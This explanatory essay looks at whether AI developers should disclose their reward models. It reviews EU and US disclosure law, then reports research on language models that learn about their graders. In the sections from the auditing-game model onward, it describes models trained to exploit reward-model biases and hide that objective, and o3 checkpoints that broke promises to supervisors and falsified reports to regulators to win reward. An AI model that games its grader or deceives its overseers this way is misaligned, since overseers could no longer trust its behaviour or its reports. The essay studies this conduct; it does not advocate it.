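In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. They aim to find which pressures make misaligned traits spread, so that developers can remove the cause. The framework could also show how much each part of a production reward contributes to sycophancy, but only to someone with the training records.

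### What the law requires

The main disclosure laws in the EU and the United States don't mention reward models or preference data, although some of their general duties probably cover both.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closest. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI must cover training methods, key design choices, what the model "is designed to optimise for", and where the training data came from. A chatbot's policy is trained to maximize the production reward, so a complete file ought to describe that reward. For models with systemic risk, the annex also requires a description of adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning, where applicable. Providers must give this file to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but they don't have to make it public.

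The Act also requires a public summary of training content. The European Commission's 2025 template for the summary covers every stage of training, including alignment, but mainly requires developers to describe broad types and sources of data. A developer could complete it without revealing how its raters chose or what instructions they followed. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it through an API or to its source code, but does not specify whether this extends to a separate reward model. Under the EU's code of practice, outside evaluators should have appropriate access, but the code does not settle what that means in practice.

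No US federal statute is known to require developers to disclose either. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The law defines training to include fine-tuning, so it probably covers preference data, but a summary can comply without including any information about biases. SB 53, which took effect the same month, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. It concerns catastrophic risks, allows redactions for trade secrets, and doesn't mention reward models.

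A European regulator could today ask a developer to describe the reward it uses in production, but researchers have no comparable right and depend on what developers choose to share.

### When a model has read about its grader

Disclosure has a risk that neither of the 2023 posts discusses. Language models learn from public text, including papers about reward models. A model that has learned what graders score highly may act on that information, even if nobody intended the papers as instructions.

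Anthropic researchers created such a model in 2025. They trained it on synthetic documents about 52 invented reward-model biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, then trained it to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without being told its objective. Three identified the objective, while the fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

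Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B and released the resulting model. After training the model on the documents, they had it write several answers to each prompt and scored each answer by how many of the invented biases it exploited. They then used DPO to make high-scoring answers more likely. They left out five biases by removing every example in which any of them applied or appeared.

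DPO made the model exploit those five more often as well, even though its training data only described them and never rewarded them. Training a model to imitate the high-scoring answers, without contrasting them with low-scoring ones, didn't produce the same generalization.

Before the team trained it to hide its objective, the model also treated the documents as facts about itself. When asked why it gave odds alongside percentages, it attributed this to biases in the reward models used in its own training and cited a University of Oxford study that exists only in the synthetic documents. A model can evidently apply a general claim about reward models to its own. But this model had been rewarded for acting on 46 of the biases, so it had good reason to rely on the documents. If a chatbot's reward model contradicted a published catalog, its training would give it reason to doubt the catalog.

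### Two copies with opposing beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models that haven't been trained to exploit a list of biases act on beliefs about graders. They used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents, teaching one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and teaching the other the reverse.

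Giving the two authorities opposite preferences was essential. In earlier trials with only one authority, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so a change in behavior didn't show whom they were trying to please.

In the main honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't complete a coding task without that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

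| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so documents describing a grader that rewards completion changed little. Most of the deception disappeared when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. A published description of a grader could therefore make a model more honest, but that honesty would depend on the model's belief that honesty earns reward.

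The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, and in preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, the late checkpoint followed the grader's preference more than the early one did. The method also gave larger gaps for two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one of them, the gap on one coding-style preference rose from 33 to 86 points.

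This is good evidence that one training run made a model more responsive to what it believed about its grader, but weaker evidence about the effect of ordinary papers. For the coding preferences, each copy of the model was trained on about 20 million tokens on a single subject just before the test, and the researchers had adjusted the usual method to make the new beliefs easier to recall. By comparison, 300 papers of 15,000 tokens each total 4.5 million tokens, or about 3 parts in 10 million of a 15-trillion-token pretraining collection. Nobody has measured the effect of so little exposure.

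In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3 by comparing published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, and the effect didn't appear there either. Either that training doesn't make Olmo responsive to beliefs about graders, or the documents didn't work well enough to reveal that it does. Højmark and colleagues had warned about this ambiguity, because they needed many attempts to make their own method reliable. vigji published the code, documents and every output, so others can check which explanation is right. For now, the replication is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker. The o3 result is the better guide to OpenAI's own models, though it comes from a single run.

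### If the model's beliefs are false

A private model that learned from the open catalogs would often be wrong about its own grader, because the catalogs are as unreliable for it as they are for a human outsider. It might learn that reward models give long answers higher scores when its developer had overcorrected for length, or that they give hedged answers lower scores when its developer had fixed that problem. It might learn from studies of Chatbot Arena that graders dislike refusals when its developer's raters preferred them.

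Training should correct some of these mistakes, because a model that acts on a false belief earns less reward. Højmark and colleagues note that further training typically reduces such errors. But the KL penalty can preserve part of the effect. Suppose the catalogs raise the share of flattering answers before reinforcement learning from 10% to 20%. Suppose also that the real reward is 0.05 lower for flattery than for correction, and that β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.1. Under the formula for the best policy, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. The share of flattering answers then falls to 13% with the catalogs and 6% without them. If the reward penalized flattery much more strongly, training would remove nearly all of it in both cases.

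Training can't correct a belief about something the grader ignores, or one that affects behavior only in situations that never come up in training. Models also misjudge what a particular test rewards. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly recognize an alignment evaluation but wrongly conclude that it rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. This mistake could make a model behave worse in the tests meant to establish whether it is safe.

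A chatbot's false beliefs about its reward model also complicate the search for private biases. If a chatbot flatters users because it has read that reward models favor flattery, its behavior will match the catalogs even if its own reward model favors correcting users. An outsider would take the match as confirmation that the private reward model favors flattery. Only scores from that model, or a training run without the catalogs, could reveal the mistake.

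These risks are a poor reason to keep reward models secret. Hundreds of papers about their biases are already public, and one more general catalog would add little risk. A developer's detailed description of its current grader deserves more care, because a model trained against that grader could learn specific, accurate details about it from the description. The developer could filter such documents out of its training data, and auditors could publish cave rates while keeping the test pairs and the highest-scoring answers private.
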